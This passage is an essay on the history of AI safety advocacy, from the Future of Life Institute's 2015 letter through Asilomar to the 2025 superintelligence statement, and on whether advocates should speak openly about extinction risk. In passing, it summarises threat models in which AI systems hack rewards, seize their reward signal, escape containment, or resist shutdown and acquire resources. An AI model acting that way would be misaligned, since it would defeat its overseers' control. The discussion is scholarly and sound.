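The institute published the letter on 11 January. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which also supported the conference, reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that the first signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is a few paragraphs long. About half of it celebrates AI's progress in tasks such as speech recognition and translation, and suggests that ending disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". The signatories then recommend more research to ensure that increasingly capable systems are robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They finish by noting that there are concrete research directions to pursue today.

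The letter's only word for anything going wrong is "pitfalls". It does not use the words "risk", "danger", "safety", "superintelligence" or "extinction", or mention human-level AI. It cites the AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009 as a precedent without mentioning that the panel had discussed an intelligence explosion and doubted there would be one. At least those signatories who feared a catastrophe were holding back.

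The order of the names also mattered. AAAI printed the letter in its magazine at the end of the year, and the journal's citation credits it to Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015). All ten people credited worked in AI, and Thomas Dietterich was AAAI's president. According to an editor's note in the magazine's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed, including many AAAI Fellows. The same ten names open the list on the institute's website, where Bostrom and the MIRI staff appear much further down. A year later, AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical of Bostrom's scenario, which was consistent with having printed the letter.

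### What appears only in the attachment

The letter came with a longer document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). Russell and Tegmark drafted it with Daniel Dewey, who held a fellowship in "Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI" at Bostrom's institute. They began with short-term research on jobs, law and ethics, then divided the technical work into four parts: verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security (keeping intruders from manipulating the system) and control ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?").

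The difference between verification and validity is easiest to see in a proof. Verifying a design means proving a statement such as "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\varphi$, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". Even if the proof is flawless, the system can still be harmful, either because $\varphi$ is false in the real world or because $\psi$ isn't what anyone wanted. Russell and his co-authors use an example from the textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. "Concrete Problems" later called this reward hacking.

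The section on long-term research uses the same four headings for systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks:

| | Present systems | Very general and capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets its specification | Proving anything about a system that repeatedly rewrites itself |
| Validity | A vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and starts again | A system that seizes control of its own reward signal |
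| Security | Keeping attackers out | Keeping the system itself inside a "container" |
| Control | Handing the wheel back to a driver | Switching off a system that has reason to prevent it |

Much of the right-hand column came from people the field regarded as outsiders. The document cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on systems that manipulate their reward signals, and MIRI's technical reports on self-modifying agents and on how hard it is to specify human values. It explains that almost any task gives a capable system a reason to avoid being shut down and to acquire resources, since both help it finish. It recommends research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction. The document listed MIRI's research programme after topics its readers already accepted, and so introduced it to people who would never have opened a MIRI report.

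To justify working on such distant systems, the drafters compared the research to home insurance. Homeowners insure against fire without thinking one is likely, and the drafters argued that a modest investment in research was justified if the chance of human-level AI was merely "non-negligible". They thought few researchers would confidently call that chance negligible, because experts had wrongly ruled things out before, as Ernest Rutherford did when he called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933. The argument is reasonable and asks a sceptic to concede very little. But an insurance policy is known to pay out after a fire, and Ng's complaint was that nobody could tell whether research done now would be any use.

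The document discusses superintelligence at the very end, in a few paragraphs that consist mostly of quotations. One is the AAAI panel's report of "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, and another is Horvitz's passage on superintelligences that might threaten humanity. The drafters endorse neither and say only that research in the area could be useful. Their own phrases for failures of advanced systems are "undesired consequences" and "higher costs". University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) observed that the intelligence explosion came up only at the end, and that even there the drafters seemed doubtful about it.

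### What a signature was worth

The open letter was broad enough that people could sign it for quite different reasons. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, one of the sceptics at the NIPS symposium that December, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. After Bostrom warned a TED audience in March 2015 about containing a superintelligent AI, Etzioni answered that AI "won't exterminate us", as Fortune (2015) reported. He and his fellow signatory Daniel Weld wanted safe machines for a reason that did not depend on superintelligence. The priorities document quotes their view that society will reject autonomous agents unless someone can credibly make them safe.

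So a signature is weak evidence that the signatory feared a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI researcher in five was seriously worried about superintelligence, that 95 percent of the worried would sign if asked, and that 80 percent of the others would too. The share of worried people among the signatories is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 0.23.$$

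Learning that somebody signed would raise the estimated chance that they were worried from 20 percent to 23 percent. Fewer unworried people would have signed a letter that mentioned extinction, so a signature would have been better evidence of worry, but the letter would have had fewer signatures overall.

The signatures were good evidence that eminent researchers were willing to sign the same letter as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which was what the organisers needed. The Future of Life Institute had not hidden its interests, and signatories could easily find out who had written the letter. The University of Washington's announcement that two of its professors had signed, *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), described the institute as a volunteer organisation working to reduce existential risks.

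The letter's careful wording helped the institute collect signatures from researchers, but it had little effect on the press. A day after the letter was published, Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, told CNET's readers about a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". Tegmark complained that the media had called the letter "apocalyptic" within a day, and invited people to read it for themselves. His complaint had some justification, but journalists also knew who had signed the letter. By 16 January they also knew what had happened at the closed conference, and McMillan (2015) opened his *Wired* story, *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, with Musk taking the stage to discuss an intelligence explosion.

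### Asilomar, 2017

The institute held its second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The best-known sceptics came too. The schedule in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists Andrew Ng on a panel about automation and work, and LeCun and Etzioni on one about human-level AI. The second afternoon again covered superintelligence, and the following morning covered law. A workshop beforehand for grant recipients addressed the risks more directly, with a panel on what could go wrong with AGI that included both Amodei and Yudkowsky. The institute had also become less secretive, and posted videos of most of the talks with the speakers' permission.

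Alexander, who attended, thought the conference was partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". By his account, the sessions on weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs let researchers tell their friends that they had come for those and had only happened to be nearby when Musk talked about superintelligence. He was guessing at the organisers' motives, and they may simply have thought all the topics important, but the timetable fits his description.

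The story about the postdoc and his professor came from one of the best-received talks, which was about "breaking the taboo" on safety research. Public sceptics of superintelligence watched prestigious people call for breaking it and heard the audience applaud. Alexander concluded that the conference had created common knowledge of an agreement, meaning that everyone knew of it and knew that the others knew. He added that it had done so "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

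The joke contains the main objection to building consensus first, which is that publicity can exaggerate agreement as well as reveal it. Publicity would have shown the postdoc and his professor that they already agreed. A sceptic in the hall at Asilomar learned that the subject had become respectable, but could easily have overestimated how many colleagues were worried. Neither applause nor signatures show whether the agreement is real or exaggerated. Alexander could not settle the question either, because the conference discouraged detailed reports of who had said what, and he gives no count of opinions.

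The participants also debated a set of principles and kept 23 of them. Tegmark wanted them to reflect a very broad consensus. Alexander found most of them "generic platitudes", and heard that reactions at other tables ranged from eye-rolling to nearly coming to blows. The institute again relied on wording that almost anyone could accept.

### A plan, or a change in the times?

In January 2019 the conference returned to Puerto Rico as Beneficial AGI 2019, with artificial general intelligence now in the title. According to CSER (2019), several groups, conferences and workshops had formed in the intervening years to make present and near-future AI safe, so this conference was intended to look further ahead.

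None of the organisers' accounts mentions a plan to win agreement on uncontroversial research first and then gradually reveal what had worried them all along. CSER's explanation is compatible with such a plan, but it could equally describe people responding to a gap. A staged plan would also predict a mild first conference, but that conference gave three hours to the intelligence explosion.

From the start, the organisers varied how much they told each audience. The public letter mentioned only pitfalls, the attachment discussed machines that resist being switched off, and guests at the closed meeting heard Bostrom and Musk. By 2019 the organisers were putting in a conference title what they had discussed in private in 2015. In the meantime, DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and several large companies had begun safety research. The earlier conferences may have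 helped to make the new title possible, but AlphaGo would have made human-level AI easier to discuss even without the Puerto Rico meeting. By 2025 the institute was asking the public to sign a call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Stuart Russell

Russell helped to organise the first two conferences, co-drafted the priorities document, headed the list of signatories and returned in 2019. He was hard to dismiss as an outsider because he had co-written the textbook from which many AI researchers had learned the subject. He later went beyond endorsing research in general terms, arguing openly in his book *Human Compatible* that superintelligent machines are possible and could be dangerous.

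Alexander reviewed Russell's book in *Book Review* and was struck by how normal it sounded. Bostrom's book had explored outrageous scenarios, justified only by the possibility that they might come true. Russell begins with Facebook, biased algorithms and self-driving cars, and shows that each goes wrong by doing what people told it to do instead of what they wanted. He then argues that a superintelligent system would have the same fault. Russell includes all the strange possibilities but doesn't dwell on them.

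He also answers Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. He writes that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. The analogy answers the claim that a distant danger can wait. It is less effective against Ng's better point, that nobody knows the design of the dangerous machine, because astronomers can at least track an asteroid.

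Russell ends his chapter on the debate by quoting a passage from Alexander that could have served as the motto of the Puerto Rico conference. Alexander wrote that sceptics and believers both want a few bright people to start on the preliminary problems, without any panic or ban on AI research. He agreed with Russell, but was uneasy that Russell's readers accept that future AI could be dangerous partly because the press has already frightened them about deepfakes, biased algorithms and radicalisation on social media. Alexander thought much of that alarm was exaggerated. He believed that Russell knew the objections, but that only a careful reader would find them in the book.

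## The case for speaking openly about superintelligence

Reticence means choosing not to mention superintelligence or extinction to an audience despite worrying about them. Its opponents agree with the Puerto Rico organisers that people judge an idea partly by who else holds it. But they argue that if the fear of superintelligence looks disreputable because few respectable people express it, respectable people who have the fear should express it.

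Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour of the AI company Conjecture make the case for openness most harshly in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). MIRI, which had decided to prioritize policy and communications over technical research, took the same side in a new communications strategy in May 2024. Nate Soares made the case in a friendlier way in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), a few months before he and Yudkowsky published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

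The people making this case were all thinking mainly about governments and the public. MIRI did not expect to convince most recognised AI experts and did not think it needed to. The arguments for openness therefore need some adapting before they apply to recruiting machine learning researchers.

### Hiding a belief

Leahy and Alfour kept meeting people who thought progress towards AGI should stop but judged this infeasible, and who publicly supported something milder to protect their credibility. This was often a responsible scaling policy, under which an AI company promises stronger safety measures as its systems become more capable. Leahy and Alfour argue that hiding a belief in a way that predictably leaves other people with false ones is lying, whatever the intention. They want people to be honest even when honesty seems to raise the risk of catastrophe. They say that manoeuvring has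 more unintended consequences than people expect, and that junior people copy their leaders.

The same argument applies to recruitment. If the leaders of a safety project talk only about delivery robots, a researcher who joins will assume that delivery robots are what worries them. She will have been misled, even if everything she heard was true, and she may choose her problems and advise her students based on that mistake.

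One reader replied that "lie" was a loaded word for this and "mislead" would have made a better essay. The reader also pointed out that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, provided they don't deny wanting $20.

Another reply, in the discussion of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, distinguishes choosing a topic from concealing a belief. Its writer had talked to policy advocates who warned officials that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The writer guessed that most of them worried more about AI taking over, but thought officials would more readily take the weapons risk seriously. The advocates did believe in the danger they described, and people in politics routinely leave things unsaid, so the writer would call it a lie only if an official asked them directly about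 a takeover and they understated the risk.

That distinction is sensible but hard to apply from outside. Another commenter gave the example of Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. When a senator asked him about the risk from AGI, Matheny answered "I don't know" and went on to recommend tests, audits and controls on computing power. The commenter thought this was a poor summary of Matheny's beliefs. Someone else thought calling it lying was a stretch, and Matheny's answer may simply have been true.

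Leahy and Alfour have the same difficulty, because their accusation depends on knowing what people who stay silent think. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately put the chance of everyone dying above 10 percent unless progress stops. A commenter who knew many of the people they criticised disagreed, saying many of them expected measures short of a pause to bring the risk below 10 percent. Other people stress present failures because those are what they care about, or because, like Amodei, they think experiments on present systems are the best way to learn about later ones.

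A follow-up essay, *On lies and liars*, allows some exceptions, such as lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding. But it also argues that honest people can lie consistently by repeating arguments that their group has refined for years. On that definition, people can be liars even when they are sincere, so calling them liars no longer shows whether they are dishonest.

### An invitation to a robustness project

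Suppose Anna funds research because she fears AI will cause human extinction. She invites Ben, who studies image recognition, to work on a driving system that recognises pedestrians in sunshine but misses them in fog. Anna believes the same kind of failure, bad behaviour in conditions missing from the training data, could be catastrophic in a far more capable machine. Ben thinks superintelligence is science fiction and wants to save pedestrians.

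Anna could truthfully tell Ben that she wants systems to cope with fog, and say no more. Leahy and Alfour would call that lying, because Ben will predictably assume that she cares mainly about road safety. The commenter who distinguished silence from lying would not call it lying, as long as she told the truth if Ben asked why she was paying.

Ben is making a decision that may take up three years of his career, and Anna's purpose affects him in practical ways. She might end the project if it began to look irrelevant to powerful systems, even though it was preventing accidents. She might count a better fog detector as a failure because nothing in it carries over to other conditions. She might also write to donors that Ben is working to prevent human extinction, and his colleagues might read it.

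An honest invitation would therefore tell Ben why Anna is funding the work, how she will judge it and how she will describe his part in it. She could briefly explain that she worries mostly about similar failures in much more capable systems, which might kill everyone, and that she will favour results likely to apply to those systems. She could add that Ben doesn't have to agree and that she won't present him as agreeing.

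She should tell him anything about her purpose that would change his decision or how he did the work. She does not owe him her estimate of the probability of extinction, or a lecture on Bostrom, unless he asks. If she suspects that he would refuse if he knew her purpose, she has more reason to tell him, because otherwise she is relying on his ignorance to get his agreement. She has less to disclose if she would pay for the fog research anyway to protect pedestrians.

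Telling Ben could help Anna too. If he knew what she wanted, he might warn her that a promising method works only when the engineers know about the fog in advance. Some of Amodei's colleagues could not see what his work on human preferences had to do with AGI, so they could not give him that kind of warning.

### Everyone waits for everyone else

Staying quiet also hides how many people are worried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 researchers privately fear a catastrophe, but each will say so only after hearing at least ten others say it. If nobody starts, all 60 stay silent, and a visitor concludes that nobody is worried. If ten of them speak anyway, the other 50 follow, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

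The Overton window is the range of views that people can express in public without seeming extreme. Leahy and Alfour told readers who felt trapped by it that they themselves were the Overton window. When the two men called for a halt to AGI, people often told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. They blamed those who agreed in private but stayed silent, which made it riskier for anyone else to speak.

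Soares tells a story like the one about the postdoc and his professor. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest remark was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI systems would improve themselves, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, and that this could begin within three years. The guests had plainly misjudged the official, though the dinner may not have been typical, since Soares had been collecting such anecdotes.

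People also have reasons to keep their allies quiet. The commenter who had talked to policy advocates found that nearly all of them worried about newcomers. If an amateur brings congressional staff a clumsy proposal for licensing AI companies, the staff may dismiss a similar proposal from a respected think tank six months later. The commenter thought this danger was real, but guessed that the range of acceptable opinion wasn't moving because so many advocates were being cautious.

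OliviaJ, a former Conjecture employee, was also torn. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, she agreed that people who don't state their beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, but found the talk of lying and cowardice "off". She used to make much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but after moving to Washington she had become more sympathetic to people who work with government.

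The argument from silence is strong when many people share the fear. If only five of the 100 researchers were worried, speaking openly would reveal that, and might make the fear look more eccentric. But people would at least know how many were worried, which they could not tell from the applause at Asilomar.

### Problems chosen because they are acceptable

People who choose problems because they seem respectable may spend years on the wrong ones. Soares illustrates this with SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for regulation strong enough to prevent it. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor then vetoed it.

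One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been even milder. Soares thought it had been too mild to make sense. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance treated AI as an ordinary industry and described regulation as a burden that would help China or protect established companies. Soares thought this was a natural reaction, because people who believed that everyone was about to die would be unlikely to respond by asking for annual reports. He admits that the evidence did not show which explanation was right.

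MIRI makes a similar argument about its own aim, a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI. It expects ordinary political bargaining to weaken strong laws into ineffective compromises, and thinks policymakers will accept something so drastic only if they understand why it is necessary. This is plausible for such a large demand, but less clearly true of research, where a small project can produce a useful result even if the people doing it don't know what it is for.

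A research field built around acceptable problems may neglect the unacceptable ones, or eventually forget them, which is one way dilution can happen. A founder of Anthropic later decided that the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) were not the right ones. But the six researchers who chose them may just have guessed wrong, as people do in a new field, and Amodei doubted that anyone could yet identify the dangers specific to powerful systems. MIRI had tried to identify them, and its later move away from technical research does not suggest that its choice of problems had worked out well.

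If superintelligence is a decade away, a few years spent on respectable problems would use up much of the time left to prepare, whereas little would be lost if it is a century away. People who expect it soon therefore have more reason to be blunt than people who share their fears but expect it much later.

### Embarrassment

Soares also thinks listeners can tell when a speaker is ashamed of a view. In his view, they tend to treat extinction from AI as a shameful thing to believe in if the speaker does, and are more likely to take it seriously when it is presented as an obvious and serious threat. MIRI likewise believes that audiences know when someone is manipulating them. It hopes that a reputation for speaking plainly will matter for longer than the invitations it loses by doing so.

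Soares says that by cowardice he means leaving things out. He is not recommending arrogance, and he says that an overconfident manner can annoy people. In comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one reader added that listeners need to feel free to disagree to be able to think about what they have heard. An opening such as "we can all agree" takes that freedom away.

Nate Soares's evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky that states the danger openly in its title. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. The two also got good responses from economists, scientists and entertainers with whom they had some faint connection, including Ben Bernanke and Stephen Fry.

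Soares acknowledges how selective this evidence is. Few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book privately. Most people who worked in AI also declined. So his best evidence for speaking bluntly comes from outside the profession that the engineering framing was meant to win over. People have also tried to test directly whether such talk puts machine learning researchers off.

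The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements, but pointed out that bluntness might not have worked in 2023 even though it worked in 2025. Conclusions about 2016 are even harder to draw, because few researchers at the time could point to an AI system that did anything alarming.

Soares saw a real chance that politicians, journalists and ordinary people would be taking the danger of extinction seriously by the end of 2025. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, according to Persuasion, a magazine that interviewed him. But in March 2026 a podcast episode about his warnings was titled *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026). That July a letter about slowing AI development was in the news, though Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague.

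### A budget for seeming strange

The best-known defence of reticence predates these essays. In 2014 Peter Hurford, a member of the effective altruism movement, argued that people have a limited number of "weirdness points" and should spend them carefully, because listeners discount strange opinions and one strange opinion makes a person's others look strange too. Someone who asks friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan and arrange to have their bodies frozen after death will probably not persuade them to do any of it. Hurford advised choosing one cause, dressing conventionally and supporting more normal policies that are almost as good. He also suggested that effective altruists might leave AI risk to MIRI and say little about it at 80,000 Hours, which later interviewed Amodei about it at length.

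Hurford called the evidence for this weak, and the advice does not always favour silence. By its logic, someone who thinks extinction from AI matters more than anything else should talk about that and hold back their other strange opinions. The advice is more useful to a person with several unusual causes than to one with a single overriding fear.

The number of unusual views a person can express without losing credibility can also change. Expressing a view is less risky to a person's reputation once respected people hold it openly, so each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. Hurford's argument may justify silence for an individual who treats that risk as fixed, although the whole group would do better if everyone spoke.

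People who wanted MIRI to save up its credibility had given it advice like Hurford's. MIRI decided to do the opposite, partly because many other organisations were already being diplomatic and few people were speaking candidly. That is a good reason for some organisations to be blunt, but it doesn't show that all of them should be. If diplomats and blunt speakers reach different audiences, a movement may want both, provided the diplomats don't deny what they believe when asked.

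### From "pitfalls" to prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's public language changed a great deal in ten years. On 22 October 2025, it released an open letter against the development of superintelligence, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*. The letter, *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". A short introduction lists the concerns behind it, from people becoming economically obsolete to "potential human extinction".

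The 2015 letter, headed by ten AI researchers, mentioned only "pitfalls". In 2025 Stuart Russell was again near the top of the list of signatories, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern machine learning. Richard Branson, the political strategist Steve Bannon and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were also near the top. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day, and by July 2026 there were more than 71,000. The institute was now mainly addressing voters and governments, so the growth in signatories is poor evidence of how researchers would have responded to such a text in 2015.

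The statement was still meant to build consensus. Its introduction says it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A commenter on *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* had been secretly circulating the text, and thought the organisers had secured some of the major names before then. As in Puerto Rico, the organisers recruited eminent people privately so that others would see their public support.

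The signatories gave different accounts of what they wanted. In Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Bengio asks for AI systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people, and for the public to have more say. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about companies that use AI to groom children and sell advertisements. Russell writes that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, but another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

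So a signature in 2025 was much clearer evidence than one in 2015 that the signer opposed a race to superintelligence, but it did not show which policy they supported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, signed because he found the text "basically common sense", and added that it was not a detailed proposal.

Speaking openly did not prevent exaggeration either. The institute released a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the existing unregulated development. Max Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently counted everyone outside the 5 percent as an opponent.

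Dean Ball, a policy writer who had recently worked on AI at the White House, was the most substantial critic. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a post by a supporter of the Statement, describes his objections. Ball thought signing was easy only because nobody had spelled out how the prohibition would work. In his view, enforcing it would take a global body with enormous power, which would itself be dangerous. He also objected to the condition that superintelligence must first be shown to be safe, because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. He said he would have kept quiet if the text had simply stated that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the condition was there to reassure people like Ball.

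Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) also criticized the proposed ban, calling it futile and potentially dangerous. The Decoder reported that some people in the field consider warnings about existential risk exaggerated or even strategic, so listeners may still doubt the motives of someone who speaks openly.

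Scott Alexander defended the vagueness, arguing that people can first establish that many of them share a goal and then work out how to reach it. Tegmark compared the Statement to early demands for a ban on child labour, which reformers made without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to enforce. He and Tegmark also disagreed about what superintelligence would be like, and so about how much to fear it.

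The supporter who described these exchanges regretted having welcomed the institute's bold letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Opponents had since used it to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause. The supporter much preferred a one-sentence statement from later that year, which compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war and proposed no policy. Its signatories included Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies were building advanced AI systems. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay made the same distinction about climate change. The commenter thought that scientists helped by saying publicly that the danger was real, but that pressing them to endorse a shrinking economy as the remedy did harm.

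## The case that present-day safety needs no catastrophe behind it

Ben, the image researcher who wanted cars to detect pedestrians in fog, had a good enough reason for his work before Anna told him hers. Many real researchers, like Ben, study failures of present systems because those failures hurt people, and don't see the work as practice for controlling a superintelligence. Some are happy to work with people like Anna. Others distrust the engineering framing because they think it leaves out the usual causes of accidents or makes a contested philosophy look like neutral science.

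### What 383 papers were about

Balint Gyevnar of the University of Edinburgh and Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University thought that discussion of AI safety had narrowed to extinction risk and neglected decades of engineering. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), they tried to find out what safety researchers actually study.

They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also had to contain a word connected with some stage of a system's life, from design to removal, but the list included "model" and "data", so nearly any machine learning paper would meet this requirement. The search returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from eleven influential works, among them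 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the priorities document from Puerto Rico and a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

The two researchers then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear need for safe algorithms as their motivation, or applied only to one narrow field. That left 383, about one in seven. They added keywords to each after reading it and sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk, adapting a list from DeepMind. From most to least common, these were:

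| Kind of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier that fails on mislabelled or corrupted data |
| Lack of monitoring | A network whose workings nobody can inspect |
| System misspecification | A system built to the wrong requirements |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent whose goals differ from what people prefer |
| Unsafe exploration | An agent that breaks a constraint while learning |
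| Adversarial attacks | Inputs designed to fool a system, or poisoned training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | A system that tampers with its reward or resists correction |

The few papers that directly discuss extinction or containing a superintelligence are in the bottom row. Most of the others would look familiar to an engineer in another field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare work on keeping learning agents within limits to control theory, and training in simulated environments to the use of flight simulators. They conclude that AI safety is a branch of technological safety, like the safety of aircraft or medicines. They stress that they don't want to diminish research on existential risk, which they regard as one part of the subject.

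The reviewers' search method partly determined what they found. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so a search for it turns up many papers about noisy data. Requiring papers to be motivated by safety should have removed most of the irrelevant ones, but the reviewers seem to have applied this requirement loosely, since the final set still included work on making older methods such as random forests tolerate outliers. They also left out most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong, where people worried about superintelligence do much of their writing. They acknowledge both omissions and that the search ended on 1 November 2023. The review is good evidence that plenty of safety research is not motivated by concern about catastrophe, but weak evidence about what share of all safety research that is.

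Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also make an argument about exclusion, which is separate from their count of papers. If people assume that working on AI safety means worrying about extinction, researchers who care about safety for other reasons may feel that the field isn't for them. The public may conclude that safety researchers have nothing to offer on ordinary failures, and people who find the predictions of extinction unconvincing may resist safety measures they would otherwise have accepted. All of this is plausible, and some researchers have objected to the association. But a review of published papers cannot show who stayed out of the field, and the number of papers in the review grew every year or nearly so after 2016, while talk of extinction was becoming more common.

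The disagreement is partly about how to define AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the view that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. On that view, Anna and Ben both do safety research, and so does somebody who checks a hiring program for racial bias. They find the view simple and appealing, but point out that it conflicts with how people in the field often describe their goal, which is in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems.

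People can focus on present harms and still care about future ones. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that works mainly on current problems. The group takes long-term risks seriously, but objects when superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need governing. Its objection is about priorities, and new evidence about how close superintelligence is could in principle answer it.

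### Proposals to bridge the two camps

Seth Baum, who had discussed "Concrete Problems" with Amodei in 2016, thought that people focused on near-term AI and people focused on long-term AI were wasting energy on their dispute. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) calls them presentists and futurists. He quotes Kate Crawford of Microsoft as a typical presentist. She had called warnings about the singularity a distraction from the "very real problems" of discrimination by existing systems.

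Baum traces the futurists' indifference to such problems to the principle that all lives count equally, which Crawford presumably shares. That principle is a reason to oppose racial bias in prison sentencing. But if it also covers future lives, and there may be vastly more of them, today's biased software can look trivial beside anything that might end civilisation. He thinks most presentist researchers are guided by professional habit instead. They consider speculation about machines far in the future untestable, and some fear that engaging in it would hurt their reputations.

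Baum instead divided people in both camps into those who want to build AI for its intellectual interest and those who care mainly about its effects on society. He wanted the second group to work together on three things: making it normal for AI researchers to care about social effects, doing technical research that helps with both present and future systems, and developing policy. His example of the technical research was "Concrete Problems", which he called "timeless". On policy, he noted that legal scholars who had learned some technical detail to deal with present systems would be better prepared for later ones.

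Baum also advised starting with present harms when talking to AI researchers, because they are "relatively easy to sell". He expected this to help with long-term risks too. Researchers who are used to thinking about the effects of their work will go on doing so as the systems become more powerful, and once they start thinking about ethics they may begin to care about future generations, as many futurists did. Baum's peace proposal is therefore also an open attempt to recruit researchers to long-term concerns. A presentist could accept it and still be irritated that it treats her work as a way to interest people in someone else's.

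His evidence for these two effects is thin. He compares researchers' habits to norms against slavery and racism, which have lasted, but people defended those norms for reasons much stronger than professional custom. He gives no figures for how many researchers move from present harms to distant ones, and an article from the Future of Life Institute (2018) gives some reason to doubt that many do. It argues that the two kinds of work hardly compete for talent because they attract different people. Those who care most about social justice are more likely to study algorithmic bias, and those who care most about the long-term future are more likely to study superintelligence. If that is right, the two camps can coexist easily, but few people will move from one to the other.

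Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, made a similar case to Baum's without asking anyone to change camps. They thought it a mistake to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected. They argued that people worried about the distant future should pay attention to the present, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could affect how things turn out. People working on immediate problems, they added, could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

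A later proposal, *Bridging the gap*, borrows a legal idea, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a practice without agreeing on why it is right. Anna and Ben could agree that companies must test a driving system in fog before selling it, without ever discussing extinction. Such an agreement works as long as both want the same test, but it doesn't help them when money is short and they have to choose between a test that saves pedestrians this year and one that might matter for a far more capable machine.

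### Real accidents

The bridging proposals treat the technical problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 as common ground. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute, thought that anyone who cared about present failures should be dissatisfied with those problems. Amodei and colleagues had illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe looked for real cases of three of them.

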